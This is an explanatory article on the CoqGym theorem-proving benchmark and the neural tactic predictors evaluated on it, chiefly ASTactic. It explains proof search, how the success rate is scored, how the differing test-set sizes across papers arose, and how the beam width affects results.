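# CoqGym and the tactic predictors tested on it: what the percentages of proved theorems measure

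## What does it mean for a program to prove a theorem in Coq?

Coq is a proof assistant. People use it to write definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language, and it checks each proof against the rules of a logic. Mathematicians have used it to check a long proof of the Feit–Thompson theorem in group theory, and computer scientists use it to show that software and hardware meet their specifications. Its developers have renamed it from "The Coq Proof Assistant" to "The Rocq Prover", completing the change with version 9.0 on 12 March 2025 (Rocq Prover release page, 2025). Most experiments on automatic proving ran on older versions, and researchers in that area still usually call it Coq.

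Coq checks proofs automatically, but people have to write most of them, which is expensive. CompCert, a C compiler, comes with a Coq proof about its output. Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, say roughly that if compilation succeeds and the C program runs without undefined behaviour (operations to which the C standard gives no meaning), the assembly code has the same observable behaviour as the source. According to the CompCert project, the compiler qualified in March 2026 for critical avionics software on ATR 42/72 aircraft. The proof took six person-years and about 100,000 lines of proof script, according to Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), *Understanding and Improving Automated Proof Synthesis for Interactive Theorem Provers*. A program that could write even a fair part of such proofs would make verified software much cheaper.

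In *Learning to Prove Theorems via Interacting with Proof Assistants*, Yang and Deng (2019) collected about 71,000 human-written proofs from 123 Coq projects to train such programs. They called the collection CoqGym and kept some of the theorems back for testing. Researchers have since reported the percentage of test theorems that each new program proves, and the best percentages have risen. A higher percentage may come from a model that has learned more about proofs, but it may also come from more attempts, more time or a different choice of theorems. To tell which, readers need to know how a program attempts a theorem and how the result is scored.

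### One proof, tactic by tactic

Take the statement that addition of natural numbers is associative: for all a, b and c, (a + b) + c = a + (b + c). In Coq a natural number is either 0 or S n, the successor of another number n. Addition works by recursion on its first argument:

- 0 + m = m
- S n + m = S (n + m)

These two equations define addition, and Coq can compute with them directly. Associativity needs a proof, which a person usually builds by giving Coq one command, called a tactic, at a time. After each tactic, Coq displays the proof state, which the reference manual's chapter on *proof mode* defines as one or more unproven goals. Each goal has a conclusion, which is the statement still to prove, and a local context of variables and hypotheses that the proof may use. All the goals share a global environment of definitions and theorems that are already available.

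Here is a complete proof, with the state that each tactic leaves on the right.

```
(start)                       goal: forall a b c : nat,
                                      (a + b) + c = a + (b + c)

intros a b c.                 a, b, c : nat
                              goal: (a + b) + c = a + (b + c)

induction a as [| a' IHa'].   b, c : nat
                              goal 1: (0 + b) + c = 0 + (b + c)

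                              a', b, c : nat
                              IHa' : (a' + b) + c = a' + (b + c)
                              goal 2: (S a' + b) + c = S a' + (b + c)

reflexivity.                  goal 1 closed, goal 2 unchanged

simpl.                        goal 2: S ((a' + b) + c) = S (a' + (b + c))

rewrite IHa'.                 goal 2: S (a' + (b + c)) = S (a' + (b + c))

reflexivity.                  no goals left

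Qed.
```

The first tactic, `intros`, names three arbitrary numbers. `induction a` then splits the goal in two, one for `a = 0` and one for `a = S a'`, and in the second case it adds the induction hypothesis `IHa'`, which is the theorem for the smaller number `a'`. `reflexivity` proves an equation whose two sides compute to the same thing. In goal 1, both sides compute to `b + c`. `reflexivity` would have failed at the start, because neither equation in the definition of addition applies when `a` is unknown. `simpl` computes as far as it can, which here moves the `S` to the outside on both sides. `rewrite IHa'` then replaces the left-hand side of the hypothesis with its right-hand side in the goal, which makes the goal's two sides identical.

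Yang and Deng use the same theorem as their example, with `trivial` where this script has `reflexivity`, and draw the proof as a tree. The theorem is the root, the later goals are the other nodes, and the tactics are the edges from each goal to its subgoals. The proof is complete when no branch ends in an open goal.

In `rewrite IHa'`, the tactic `rewrite` takes the premise `IHa'` as its argument. A premise is any hypothesis, definition or lemma that the tactic can use. Choosing one is easy here because the local context holds only one hypothesis, but it is much harder in a large project. Yang and Deng counted 13,340 premises for the average theorem in CompCert.

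### What the kernel checks

The tactics in the script are instructions for building a proof term. Coq relies on a correspondence between logic and programming in which a statement is a type and a proof of the statement is a program of that type. So a proof of associativity is a function that takes three numbers and returns evidence that the equation holds for them. An unfinished proof is a term with one hole for each open goal, and each tactic fills a hole or replaces it with smaller ones.

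At `Qed`, Coq passes the finished term to its kernel, a small type checker, which verifies that the term is well-typed and that its type matches the theorem statement. Users therefore don't have to trust the tactics that built the term. According to the Rocq Prover manual, a user can install a complicated plug-in without worrying about bugs in it, because the kernel will check whatever it produces. Monniaux and Boulmé add that a tactic may even call an external tool without enlarging the part of Coq that has to be trusted. A neural network that suggests tactics doesn't have to be trusted either. It can waste time, but a wrong suggestion will not get a false theorem past a sound kernel.

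*Proof by Induction*, a chapter of the widely used Coq textbook Software Foundations, describes an informal proof, written in ordinary English, as an act of communication with no universal standard, because it has to convince readers who want different amounts of detail. A Coq proof only has to pass Coq's check, so a researcher can run a prover on thousands of theorems and count the successes without human graders. The prover gets no credit for an argument that merely looks right, and it can't substitute an easier theorem, because the statement comes from the original project. The scoring program must not count a proof that ends with `Admitted`, a command that gives up on the proof and declares the goal an axiom.

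The kernel is software and has had bugs. Monniaux and Boulmé cite an average of one critical bug a year. The Rocq Prover changelog for version 9.1, from September 2025, lists three repairs to the guard check, the part of the kernel that makes sure recursive functions terminate. Each of the three bugs had led to an inconsistency, so it could have been used to prove a false statement. Doing so takes rather peculiar definitions, however, and Monniaux and Boulmé consider it highly unlikely that the developers of CompCert would trigger such a bug by mistake and fail to notice. This seems even less likely for a program that combines ordinary tactics such as `apply` and `rewrite`, so a benchmark can treat the proofs Coq accepts as correct.

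### Predicting and searching

Most provers trained on CoqGym have two parts, a tactic predictor and a proof search. The predictor is a model that takes a proof state and ranks candidate next tactics, having learned from human proofs which tactics tend to suit which states. The search runs those candidates in Coq, tracks the resulting states, backtracks when a path leads nowhere, and stops when it completes a proof or reaches a limit. The predictor can't guarantee that a tactic will run, so the search has to test it in Coq.

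A smaller theorem, n = n + 0, shows how the two work. Addition is defined by cases on its first argument, which is unknown in n + 0, so the theorem does not follow directly from the definition. Software Foundations goes through the attempts a beginner might make, and a search program could easily make the same ones. Suppose the state contains a number n and the goal n = n + 0, and the predictor ranks `reflexivity` first, then `simpl`, `destruct n` and `induction n`.

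1. The program sends `reflexivity`. Coq rejects it, because the two sides do not compute to the same expression. The state has not changed, and the program takes the next candidate.
2. The program sends `simpl`. Coq accepts the tactic, but there is nothing to simplify, so the new state is the same as the old one. The program compares the two, finds the repeat and discards the candidate. Without this comparison it might apply `simpl` over and over until its time ran out.
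3. The program sends `destruct n`, which splits the goal into the cases n = 0 and n = S n' but supplies no induction hypothesis. `reflexivity` closes the first case. In the second, `simpl` gives S n' = S (n' + 0), and what remains is to show that n' equals n' + 0, which is the original problem with a new letter. Another `destruct` would only lead to the same place one level down. Once the program has used up its candidates there, or has reached a limit on depth, it backtracks: it undoes these steps and returns to n = n + 0.
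4. The program sends `induction n`. The cases are the same two, but the second now comes with the hypothesis IHn' : n' = n' + 0. `reflexivity` closes the first case again, and `simpl`, `rewrite <- IHn'` and `reflexivity` close the second.

The arrow in that last `rewrite` makes Coq use the hypothesis from right to left, turning n' + 0 into n'. In the other direction, the tactic would replace every n' with n' + 0 and leave the goal S (n' + 0) = S (n' + 0 + 0), which is longer than before. A predictor has to get such details right as well as the name of the tactic.

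Some mistakes in the trace waste much more time than others. A rejected tactic or a repeated state takes only one exchange with Coq, but `destruct n` was legal, so the program had to explore everything below it before abandoning it. A predictor that ranked `induction n` first would have avoided all of this. A program with the worse ranking can still find the same proof if it has time to explore the bad branch. Either a better model or a longer search can therefore turn a failure into a success, and the count of proved theorems does not show which one did.

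Whether the program finds a proof also depends on its beam width, the number of candidates it keeps for each state. With a beam width of three, the program above would never have tried `induction n`, and more time would have helped only if it found another proof. A wider beam includes more good tactics but also more bad branches. Yang and Deng searched depth-first, following one branch as far as it went before trying the next, and later researchers changed the search order too. Most of the tools share the same basic loop. Zhang and colleagues, who studied six provers, illustrate it with five candidates for one state. Among them, Coq rejects `apply h`, `simpl` leaves the state unchanged, and `auto` makes progress, so the program adds `auto` to the script and gets the model's next suggestions.

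### The success rate

The usual score is the success rate. For a prover, a set of test theorems and a search budget, meaning all that the prover may spend on one theorem, it is

success rate = (test theorems for which the prover finds, within the budget, a proof that Coq accepts) ÷ (all test theorems).

A theorem counts as proved only if the program completes the whole proof. A search that closes nine goals out of ten gets no more credit than one that never gets past the first tactic. Every theorem counts equally, whether its human proof takes two lines or fifty. The test theorems in CoqGym already have human proofs, so a failure is not evidence that a theorem is false, only that the program did not find a proof within its search limits.

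The budget can change the rate considerably. Yang and Deng ran CoqHammer, a tool that sends goals to external automatic provers, on CoqGym's 13,137 test theorems with two different time limits. It proved 17.8% with its default limit of 20 seconds and 24.8% with ten minutes, so the extra time alone added about 920 theorems. A budget can also include more than time. Yang and Deng limited their own model to 300 tactics as well as ten minutes, and a researcher can also increase the budget by adding processors or running several searches on each theorem.

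The choice of theorems also matters because some are much easier than others. To compare their six provers on equal terms, Zhang and colleagues had to cut the 13,137 theorems to 8,879, because some of the tools needed newer versions of Coq and the available results covered different parts of the test set. Such a cut can change a prover's percentage even if it finds no new proofs. For example, a prover that succeeds on 1,300 of 13,000 theorems has a rate of 10%. If 3,000 theorems are removed and the prover had solved only 100 of those, its rate rises to 12%, or 1,200 of 10,000.

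## What is in CoqGym, and which theorems are used for testing?

The proofs in CoqGym come from the Coq standard library and the Coq Package Index, a public list of Coq projects. Yang and Deng compiled the standard library and a few widely used packages by hand, then tried the rest with simple build commands. They kept whatever compiled, which left 123 projects and 3,061 source files containing proofs. A project could fail to compile because it needed another version of Coq or a missing library. CoqGym was far more varied than GamePad, an earlier data set whose 1,602 theorems all came from the formal proof of the Feit–Thompson theorem.

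According to a participant in *Machine learning and hammers for Coq*, a thread on the Coq forum, CoqGym's builders took project addresses from the wrong fields of the package index and so missed many big libraries. The thread mentions corn and math-classes, two large developments in constructive analysis and algebra. One participant concludes that the collection is skewed and may not be a good benchmark. It is hard to guess whether the missing libraries would have raised or lowered the predictors' scores, but CoqGym is certainly not a random sample of Coq proofs.

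### From source files to proof trees

A tactic predictor learns from human-written tactics and the proof states between them. A Coq source file contains the tactics but not the proof states, which Coq computes as it runs the file. Coq had no ready-made interface for extracting this information, so Yang and Deng modified Coq and used SerAPI, a tool that lets other programs exchange data with Coq. They ran the human proofs and recorded the goals, local contexts and environment at each step. They did not change the part of Coq that checks proofs, so it still accepts the same proofs as before.

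For each proof, CoqGym stores every premise in scope, including those imported from other libraries, in the form that Coq's kernel uses. A model given only the source text would have to infer what each abbreviation stands for and which imported lemmas are available.

Yang and Deng then rebuilt each proof as a tree by tracking which goals appeared and disappeared after each tactic. Suppose the open goals are 2 and 7 before a tactic and 8, 9 and 7 after it. Goals 8 and 9 have replaced goal 2, so they must be its children. This method fails when one tactic acts on several goals at once, because it is then unclear which new goal came from which old one. Coq's goal selector allows this, but people seldom use it. Yang and Deng discarded all such proofs and lost less than 1% of the data.

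One of the saved proofs is of a theorem called `get_set_same`, from StructTact, a small library of lemmas and tactics. The theorem concerns lists that pair keys with values: if you store a value under a key and then look up the key, you get that value back. Its whole human proof is one line:

```
induction l; intros; simpl; repeat (break_match; simpl); subst; congruence.
```

The semicolons chain several tactics into a single command, which CoqGym records as one step. The tree has only one node, the theorem itself. Another author might have spread the same argument over ten steps. The recorded steps can also include bullets, which are marks such as `+` and `-` that people use to lay out a proof. The number of steps is therefore only a rough guide to how hard a proof is.

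In the *CoqGym* code repository, Yang and Deng (2019) warn that a faster computer will probably hit fewer time limits and so extract more proofs from the same files. They ask people to download the finished data for benchmarking instead of extracting it again.

### Short proofs cut from long ones

Long proofs are hard to learn from, so Yang and Deng also made shorter proofs from parts of them. Any goal in the middle of a proof can serve as a theorem once its local context is added to the environment. Its simplest proof is the rest of the human script, but this may still be long, so they shortened it by treating some of the later goals as premises.

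In the associativity proof, the goal just after `intros` is (a + b) + c = a + (b + c), and the human proof continues with `induction a`. The synthetic version assumes the two resulting cases as premises, runs `induction a` and finishes with `auto`, a built-in tactic that can apply those premises. The successor case mentions a number a' that does not exist before the induction, so its premise has to be stated for every a'. The synthetic proof shows only that associativity follows if both cases hold. This is much weaker than the original theorem, but it isolates the decision to use induction.

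Yang and Deng made synthetic proofs of one to four steps in this way:

| Steps | Synthetic proofs |
|---|---:|
| 1 | 159,761 |
| 2 | 109,602 |
| 3 | 79,967 |
| 4 | 61,126 |

CoqGym also contains 410,456 synthetic proofs, almost six times the number of human proofs. ASTactic, the tactic predictor introduced with CoqGym, was not trained on any of them, because it learns from single steps and the synthetic proofs only repeat steps from the human ones. The usual CoqGym counts, including the 13,137 test theorems, cover human proofs only.

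CoqGym contains 70,856 human proofs, which average 9.1 steps and 8.7 intermediate goals. At an average step, the environment holds about 10,350 premises and the local context another 5.6. The average number of premises in the environment ranges from 661 for theorems in InfSeqExt, a library about infinite sequences, to 13,340 for those in CompCert. Of all the tactics, 53% take at least one argument.

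### Splitting by project

Yang and Deng put 43,844 proofs in a training set, 13,875 in a validation set for tuning the model, and 13,137 in a test set. They assigned each project to a single set, so no test theorem comes from a project that the model trained on. They say to train the final model on the training and validation sets together, which is why later papers usually report 57,719 training theorems.

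A random split of the theorems would have made the test much easier, because neighbouring theorems in a Coq file often have nearly the same proof. *Graph2Tac* (2024), a paper on another family of Coq provers, gives an example of three consecutive facts that all have the proof `by case: ctiW`. A random split would probably put at least one of the three in the training set, and a model could then prove the others by repeating that proof. A split by project keeps all three in the same set, and the model has to handle names and definitions that are new to it, as it would if someone used it on a new piece of software.

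New definitions seem to make theorems much harder to prove. *Graph2Tac* also uses whole packages for testing, and counts how many of the definitions behind each test theorem were absent from training. The best provers solved over 60% of the theorems with no new definitions, compared with about 26% for one of the leading models on the full test set. Success generally fell as the number of new definitions grew. But larger developments tend to have more new definitions and may be harder for other reasons too, so the fall is not due to new definitions alone.

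Splitting by project still leaves some overlap between the training and test data. The test project verdi, a framework for verifying distributed systems, builds on StructTact, which is in the training set. A model may therefore have trained on proofs that use StructTact's lemmas and custom tactics before being tested on verdi. Splitting by project also doesn't remove theorems copied from one project to another. *Rango* (2024) reports that CoqStoq, a later data set, excludes any training file containing a theorem whose statement exactly matches one in the validation or test set.

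The test proofs are also longer than the others. Yang and Deng report that the human proofs in the test set average 12.5 steps. If they counted steps the same way throughout, the training and validation proofs average about 8.3.

### The 27 test projects, and CompCert

*Test projects*, a status page for Proverbot9001, a tactic predictor that came after ASTactic, lists all 27 projects in the test set. They can be grouped roughly by subject as follows.

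| Kind | Projects |
|---|---|
| Distributed systems and program logics | verdi, verdi-raft, disel, UnifySL, hoare-tut |
| Theory of programs and processes | weak-up-to, dblib, coqrel |
| Algorithms and data structures | buchberger, huffman, tree-automata, dep-map |
| Number theory | chinese, zchinese, fermat4, fundamental-arithmetics |
| Analysis, geometry and topology | coquelicot, angles, jordan-curve-theorem |
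| Logic, sets and computability | zfc, zorns-lemma, goedel, coq-library-undecidability |
| Support for writing proofs | PolTac, coq-procrastination |
| Demonstrations and puzzles | demos, coqoban |

The 27 projects are an odd mixture, so a single percentage over all of them averages over very different kinds of work. The project verdi-raft verifies a protocol that keeps several servers in agreement even when some of them fail, while coqoban is a version of the puzzle game Sokoban. The projects chinese and zchinese both prove the Chinese remainder theorem.

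CompCert is in the corpus but not in the list of test projects, so it must be in the training or validation set, and a model trained on both sets has seen its proofs. The success rate on the CoqGym test set therefore does not include CompCert's theorems. This is easy to miss because papers name CompCert when they describe the benchmark. For example, *Passport* (2022), which introduces another tactic predictor, lists it among the compilers in CoqGym.

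Some researchers do test on CompCert, but with a different split. *QEDCartographer* (2024), a paper about a better search procedure, uses the split from the original Proverbot9001 experiments: 162 of CompCert's proof files for training and 13 files, with 507 theorems, for testing. Training on most of a project and testing on the rest is a fair simulation of using a tool on a project already under way, but it is an easier test than a project the model hasn't seen. In CoqStoq, CompCert is a test project, so none of it is used for training.

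### Old versions of Coq

A proof that works in one version of Coq may fail in the next, so Yang and Deng's repository contains fixed versions of Coq, SerAPI, CoqHammer and all the projects. They recommend a ready-made software image because the installation is hard to get right. Zhang and colleagues used Coq 8.9.0, from 2019, when they set up the original environment for their 2026 study. A tool built inside this environment can be run on the same theorems as ASTactic. TacTok, a successor to ASTactic, works this way, and the installation instructions in *The TacTok automated Coq proof script synthesis tool* require the same old version of OCaml, the language in which Coq is written.

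Tools built for newer versions of Coq have more difficulty using CoqGym. *CoqPilot, a plugin for LLM-based generation of proofs* (2024) describes a tool that needs Coq 8.15 or later, so its developers could not make full use of CoqGym. They tested it on a single project, IMM, under Coq 8.19. Proverbot9001 runs on unmodified Coq and extracts its own data, so its developers could use newer releases of the test projects. They ran only projects that supported Coq 8.10, 8.11 or 8.12, according to Proverbot9001's *Comparison to other projects*.

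A newer release of a project can contain different theorems, so two papers can report results on the same project without having attempted the same theorems. In *Machine learning and hammers for Coq*, Alex Sanchez-Stern, who wrote Proverbot9001, first reports that coquelicot, a library for real analysis, would not build, because its website gave Coq 8.7 as the latest supported version. Another participant replied that the website was out of date and that release 3.2.0 worked with every version since 8.8. Sanchez-Stern then added that release to the comparison. According to *Graph2Tac*, coquelicot has 1,467 theorems in CoqGym and 1,743 in the Proverbot9001 results. PolTac fell from 363 to 309. The goedel project, which had 606 theorems in CoqGym, has since merged into another project, and the package that still carried its name held only 17% of them.

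### Five sizes of test set

These differences have produced at least five totals for what papers call the CoqGym test set.

| Theorems | Projects | Where the number comes from |
|---:|---:|---|
| 13,137 | 27 | Yang and Deng's full test set |
| 10,782 | 26 | The same data without coq-library-undecidability, as in *Passport* |
| 12,161 | 26 | The count in *QEDCartographer*, also without that project |
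| 11,998 | 27 | Proverbot9001's results on newer versions of Coq |
| 8,879 | 24 | Theorems that Zhang and colleagues could compare across six tools |

TacTok was the first predictor tested on the smaller set of 10,782 theorems. Its developers could not reproduce ASTactic's results on coq-library-undecidability, a collection of proofs that no algorithm can solve certain problems, because Coq reported internal errors. They left the project out, which removed 2,355 theorems, or 18% of the test set, and *Passport* did the same. Zhang and colleagues later ran ASTactic, Passport and both of TacTok's models on all 27 projects, so the errors were avoidable.

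The counts of 12,161 and 10,782 theorems cover the same 26 projects. The larger count includes 1,379 theorems that, according to *QEDCartographer*, the older tools' framework cannot parse. Earlier papers left these out, while *QEDCartographer* counts them as failures for the older tools. It therefore gives ASTactic a success rate of 10.9%, whereas the same proofs would give about 12.3% without the extra theorems. The lower figure is reasonable from a user's point of view, since a tool cannot prove a theorem it cannot parse. But it reflects the quality of the surrounding software as well as that of the predictor.

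The paper is slightly inconsistent about the number of test theorems. It gives 12,161 and soon afterwards refers to the 10,782 on which it measured performance. Its main result is 2,445 proved theorems, or 21.4%, but 2,445 is 20.1% of 12,161 and 22.7% of 10,782, so the number of proved theorems is safer to use here than the percentage.

Zhang and colleagues cut their comparison of six tools to 8,879 theorems, the smallest of the test sets. Two of the tools, Proverbot9001 and PALM (a prover based on a language model), would not run in the original environment. The cut makes the comparison fair but leaves out 32% of the original test set.

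Dropping a project from the test set can reverse the ranking of two provers. For example, a hypothetical test set might have 10,000 theorems in many small projects and 2,500 in one large project.

| | Small projects | Large project | All theorems | Without the large project |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Prover A | 1,200 of 10,000 | 50 of 2,500 | 10% | 12% |
| Prover B | 1,000 of 10,000 | 500 of 2,500 | 12% | 10% |

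Prover B is ahead on the full set because it does well on the large project. If that project fails to run, Prover A is ahead by the same margin, although neither program has changed. The large project in this invented example has 20% of the theorems, only slightly more than coq-library-undecidability's share of the real test set.

Large projects dominate the percentage even when no theorems are excluded. The 26 projects contain 10,782 theorems, with about 2,100 in the largest and two in the smallest. The largest and six others (coquelicot, UnifySL, buchberger, disel, jordan-curve-theorem and goedel) contain about two thirds of the total. A prover that improved from 10% to 20% on coquelicot would gain about 1.4 percentage points overall, while one that went from proving none of the 18 theorems in hoare-tut, a tutorial, to proving all of them would gain less than 0.2. Averaging the 26 project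 rates with equal weight would remove this imbalance but create another, since one extra proof in hoare-tut would then count as much as about 80 in coquelicot.

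## How does ASTactic write a tactic, and how well did it do?

ASTactic, the tactic predictor that Yang and Deng published with CoqGym, builds each tactic from parts and takes most of the names in it from the current proof state. Most earlier programs reused tactics that people had already written. SEPIA, a Coq prover from 2015, learned a finite set of tactics from existing proofs and tried the same ones on every theorem, so it could send `apply x` to Coq when nothing called x existed. TacticToe, a prover for the proof assistant HOL4, looked up tactics that people had used on similar goals. A copied tactic can fail on test theorems from a new project because it may name a lemma that the project doesn't have.

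### The tactics it can write

The parts come from a grammar, a set of rules for expanding a symbol into smaller pieces until only words are left. Yang and Deng counted how often each type of tactic occurs in CoqGym and put the common ones into the grammar by hand. Of its 48 kinds of tactic, 21 never take an argument. These include `split`, `reflexivity` and decision procedures such as `ring` and `lia`, which automatically solve whole classes of algebra and arithmetic problems.

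The grammar leaves out compound tactics, such as those joined by semicolons, and any tactic defined within a project. ASTactic therefore could not write the one-line proof of `get_set_same` quoted earlier, which uses semicolons, `repeat` and StructTact's own `break_match`. Yang and Deng don't consider the loss of compound tactics a severe handicap, since any proof can be written without them, but the proofs get longer. If a variable has ten possible forms, a person can finish all ten cases with one line, `destruct x; simpl; reflexivity`. ASTactic needs one `destruct` and then two tactics for each case, and the search has to find all 21.

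When a tactic takes a Coq expression as its argument, ASTactic can supply only an identifier, which is the name of something that already exists. Han, Rute and colleagues (2021), in *Proof Artifact Co-Training for Theorem Proving with Language Models*, give the example of proving that some real number x satisfies x + 3 = 0. The direct proof supplies −3, but ASTactic's `exists` accepts only a name from the local context. A solver that can't produce a step in one proof can sometimes still prove the theorem another way. *Graph2Tac* describes a theorem about ordered structures whose human proof introduces a new intermediate expression. Only one of the learned solvers in that study could construct such an expression, but Coq's built-in `firstorder` tactic also proved the theorem.

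The last restriction is that ASTactic reads at most 10 of the thousands of premises usually available from the environment, though it reads the whole local context. It therefore usually can't write `apply` followed by the name of a standard-library theorem, but it can still use some of these theorems indirectly. For example, `auto with arith` makes Coq search a ready-made collection of arithmetic lemmas, and the grammar includes the names of eleven such collections.

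### Turning the proof state into vectors

CoqGym stores the goal and each premise as a syntax tree. In the tree for a' + b, roughly speaking, the addition is a node with a' and b below it. ASTactic turns each tree into a vector, a list of 256 numbers, using a TreeLSTM. This is a neural network that works upwards from the leaves, and at each node it computes

```
(c, h) = f_update(n, c_1, ..., c_K, h_1 + ... + h_K)
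```

Here n is the type of the node, K is the number of its children, and c_1 to c_K and h_1 to h_K are the vectors already computed for those children. The hidden state h summarises everything below the node. The memory cell c is a second vector that helps carry information up from deep in the tree. Training determines the function f_update. At the root, h represents the whole term, and three extra entries show whether the term is the goal, a premise from the environment or a premise from the local context.

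Adding up the children's hidden states discards their order, so x − y and y − x may get the same vector unless the tree marks the positions in some other way. According to *Passport*, ASTactic also encodes only the category of an identifier and not its name, partly because its developers worried that uninformative names such as x would make the model worse. The statements a + b = b + a and a * b = b * a therefore get the same encoding, although their proofs need different lemmas.

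### Growing the tactic

A second network, the decoder, writes the tactic. It starts from a single node, `tactic_expr`, and expands one node at a time, finishing each branch before it starts the next. It is built around a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a network that carries a state vector from step to step and learns how much of the old state to keep. At step t the decoder computes

```
w_i = f_att(s_{t-1} : r_i)
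u_t = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + ... + w_m r_m
s_t = f_GRU(s_{t-1}, [a_{t-1} : p_t : n_t : g : u_t])
```

A colon joins two vectors end to end. The symbols are:

- s_t is the decoder's state after step t, and s_{t-1} is the state before it.
- r_i is the vector of the i-th premise, out of m premises.
- w_i is the weight of that premise, which a small two-layer network, f_att, computes from the decoder's state and the premise.
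- u_t is the sum of the premise vectors, each multiplied by its weight.
- a_{t-1} is the grammar rule that expanded the previous node.
- p_t combines the state at the parent node with the rule that expanded the parent.
- n_t is the grammar symbol at the current node.
- g is the vector of the goal, which stays the same while the decoder writes the tactic.

The first two lines are a form of attention: they let the decoder rely mainly on the premises that matter for the choice at hand. The new state then gives a probability for each grammar rule:

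```
q_t = softmax(W_R · f(s_t))
```

The function f is a linear layer followed by tanh, which maps each number to between −1 and 1. The matrix W_R has one learned row for each rule, so the product contains one score per rule. Softmax replaces each score z with e^z and divides by the total of these values, so the results are positive and sum to 1. The decoder picks the most probable rule among those that fit the current symbol.

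How ASTactic chooses an argument depends on the argument's type. For the name of a premise, it scores each premise with the same kind of formula it uses for w_i, but computed from the new state s_t, and then applies softmax to the scores. For an integer, as in `constructor 2`, it chooses among 1, 2, 3 and 4, because most integers in the data are in that range. For a quantified variable, as in `simple induction n`, it randomly picks one of the quantified variables in the goal.

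### Writing "rewrite IHa'"

In the associativity proof, the goal after `simpl` was S ((a' + b) + c) = S (a' + (b + c)), and the local context held a', b, c and the hypothesis IHa'. Yang and Deng use this state to illustrate ASTactic. The decoder needs five steps to write the next tactic:

| Step | Symbol | What the decoder chooses | Alternatives |
|---:|---|---|---|
| 1 | `tactic_expr` | `rewrite`, followed by `rewrite_term_list1` and `in_clause` | 47 other kinds of tactic |
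| 2 | `rewrite_term_list1` | a single `rewrite_term` | a longer list |
| 3 | `rewrite_term` | a name with no arrow | a name after → or ← |
| 4 | `QUALID` | the premise IHa' | every other premise it has read |
| 5 | `in_clause` | nothing, so Coq rewrites the goal | rewrite a hypothesis, or everything |

Step 5 shows why the update includes p_t. The decoder has just finished an argument, but its next choice belongs to the `rewrite` from step 1. p_t gives the decoder the parent's state and rule directly.

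The grammar rules out malformed tactics such as `rewrite rewrite`, but with 4 local premises and 10 from the environment, it still allows 294 ways to rewrite with a single name: 14 names times 3 arrow settings times 7 places to rewrite (4 of them local premises). Coq would reject most of these. The network has to learn from examples that IHa' is an equation and b is only a number.

In an actual search, ASTactic would not have produced the name IHa', because its grammar has no `as` clause. The person who wrote the proof chose that name with `induction a as [| a' IHa']`. ASTactic can write `induction a`, after which Coq names the hypothesis IHa by default. The different name does no harm, because the decoder selects a premise by its vector and then copies the name Coq gave it.

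### Learning from human steps

Yang and Deng trained ASTactic on about 190,000 proof steps, 121,644 from the training projects and 68,180 from the validation projects. Based on CoqGym's average proof length, the human-written proofs in those projects contain roughly half a million steps, so ASTactic trained on well under half of them. Many of the missing steps are probably tactics that the grammar can't express.

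Each training example pairs a proof state with the tactic a person used there. Training reduces a loss, which is smaller when the model gives a higher probability to the rules and arguments in the human tactic. If the person wrote `split` but the model gives `apply H` a higher probability, the human tactic has no argument to compare with `H`. Training therefore uses teacher forcing, in which the model predicts each expansion but the tree always follows the human tactic.

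Training made five passes over the data and took a few days on one GeForce GTX 1080, a graphics card for home computers. Coq didn't check the predictions during training, so the model got no credit for a different tactic that would have worked equally well. In the associativity proof, both `trivial` and `reflexivity` close the base case, but the loss rewards only the one in the human script. *Passport*, which trains its models in the same way, explains that there is no clear way to tell how good an alternative tactic is. Another weakness is that human proofs contain only states that people reached on the way to a finished proof, so the model was trained on few examples of what to do after a bad tactic in a search.

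### 12.2% of the test theorems

For testing, Yang and Deng combined the model with a depth-first search. At each proof state, the decoder runs a beam search, which builds several partial tactics in parallel, keeps the most promising, and returns the 20 best complete tactics. The program tries these in order in Coq and backtracks when a proof state repeats. It searches at most 50 steps deep, with a limit of 300 tactics and 10 minutes per theorem. The tests ran on two processor cores without a graphics card, since Coq took longer to execute the tactics than the model took to generate them.

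These are the results on all 13,137 test theorems, with the numbers of theorems worked out from the percentages:

| Method | Success rate | Theorems, about |
|---|---:|---:|
| `trivial` | 2.4% | 320 |
| `auto` | 2.9% | 380 |
| `intuition` | 4.4% | 580 |
| `easy` | 4.9% | 640 |
| ASTactic | 12.2% | 1,600 |
| ASTactic with `auto` | 12.8% | 1,680 |

ASTactic proved two and a half times as many theorems as `easy`, the best of the built-in tactics, but only about half as many as CoqHammer did in ten minutes. In the last row, the program first tried `auto` on each goal and used ASTactic's suggestions only if `auto` failed. This proved only about 80 more theorems, perhaps because ASTactic could already choose `auto`.

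All four built-in tactics are in ASTactic's grammar, so the table compares a single call to `easy` with a search that can call `easy`, `auto` and 46 other kinds of tactic up to 300 times in total. Some of the difference must come from the number of attempts. A search over the same grammar with an untrained ranking would have helped to separate this effect from that of training, but Yang and Deng did not report one. They did report that ASTactic needed only a few hundred tactics per theorem where SEPIA used 10,000, which suggests that the trained model guided the search fairly well.

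*Passport* could not reproduce the 12.2% exactly, so it trained its own version of ASTactic with the same vector sizes as its other models and called it "ASTactic-like".

### Changing only the beam width

Yang and Deng varied the beam width in an experiment that gives a clearer sign of how much the search contributes. The number of theorems is again calculated from the percentage.

| Beam width | Success rate | Theorems, about | Average time |
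|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1.0% | 130 | 0.2 s |
| 5 | 6.5% | 850 | 1.2 s |
| 10 | 10.8% | 1,420 | 2.2 s |
| 15 | 12.0% | 1,580 | 2.7 s |
| 20 | 12.2% | 1,600 | 3.3 s |
| 25 | 11.7% | 1,540 | 3.9 s |

With a beam width of 1, ASTactic generates only one candidate tactic at each step, so one rejected tactic ends the attempt. At this width it proves fewer theorems than a single call to `trivial`. Going from 1 candidate to 20 multiplies the number of proofs by about twelve without any change to the model. The model still matters, because it determines which 20 tactics are tried out of all those the grammar allows. But its first choice is seldom right at every step of a proof, so most of the score depends on trying alternatives.

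Beyond 20 the score falls, by about 65 theorems at width 25. Yang and Deng think that the program probably spends too long in unpromising branches. Depth-first search makes this likely, because the program has to exhaust everything below its first accepted tactic before it can try the second. Suppose that the first tactic leads nowhere and the second would finish the proof. Below the first, Coq accepts about half of the candidates, and each of those leads to a state where every candidate fails. The program then runs this many tactics before it gets to the second one:

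- at width 20, 1 + 20 + (10 × 20) = 221
- at width 25, 1 + 25 + (12 × 25) = 326

The limit is 300 tactics, so the program finds the proof at width 20 but misses it at width 25, although the right tactic had the same rank both times. Widening the beam from 20 to 25 helps when the right tactic ranks between 21st and 25th, but hurts when the extra candidates use up the 300 tactics before the program finds the proof. A different search order or a higher limit could change which width works best.

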